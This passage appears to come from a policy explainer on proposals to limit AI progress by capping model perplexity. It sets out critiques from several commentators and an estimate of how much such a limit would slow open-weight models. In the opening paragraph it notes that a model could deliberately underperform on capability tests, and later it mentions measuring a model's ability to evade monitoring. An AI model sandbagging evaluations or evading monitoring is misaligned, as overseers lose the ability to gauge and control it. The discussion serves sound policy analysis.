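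The second drawback is that, under a limit, a developer gains if its model looks less capable than it is, whereas most candidates gain by looking more capable. Tests of the finished model have the same weakness if the model can underperform deliberately.

Mowshowitz (2026), an independent commentator, raised similar doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, but noted that companies are hard to compare because their models differ in training data and in how they divide up text. He also noted that OpenAI's pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have done little to slow the company's progress in those years.

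Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among downloadable reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months. He is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed those companies to find other ways to improve them.

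Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Pachocki had proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan also wants to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of building new models, and people's progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

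Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
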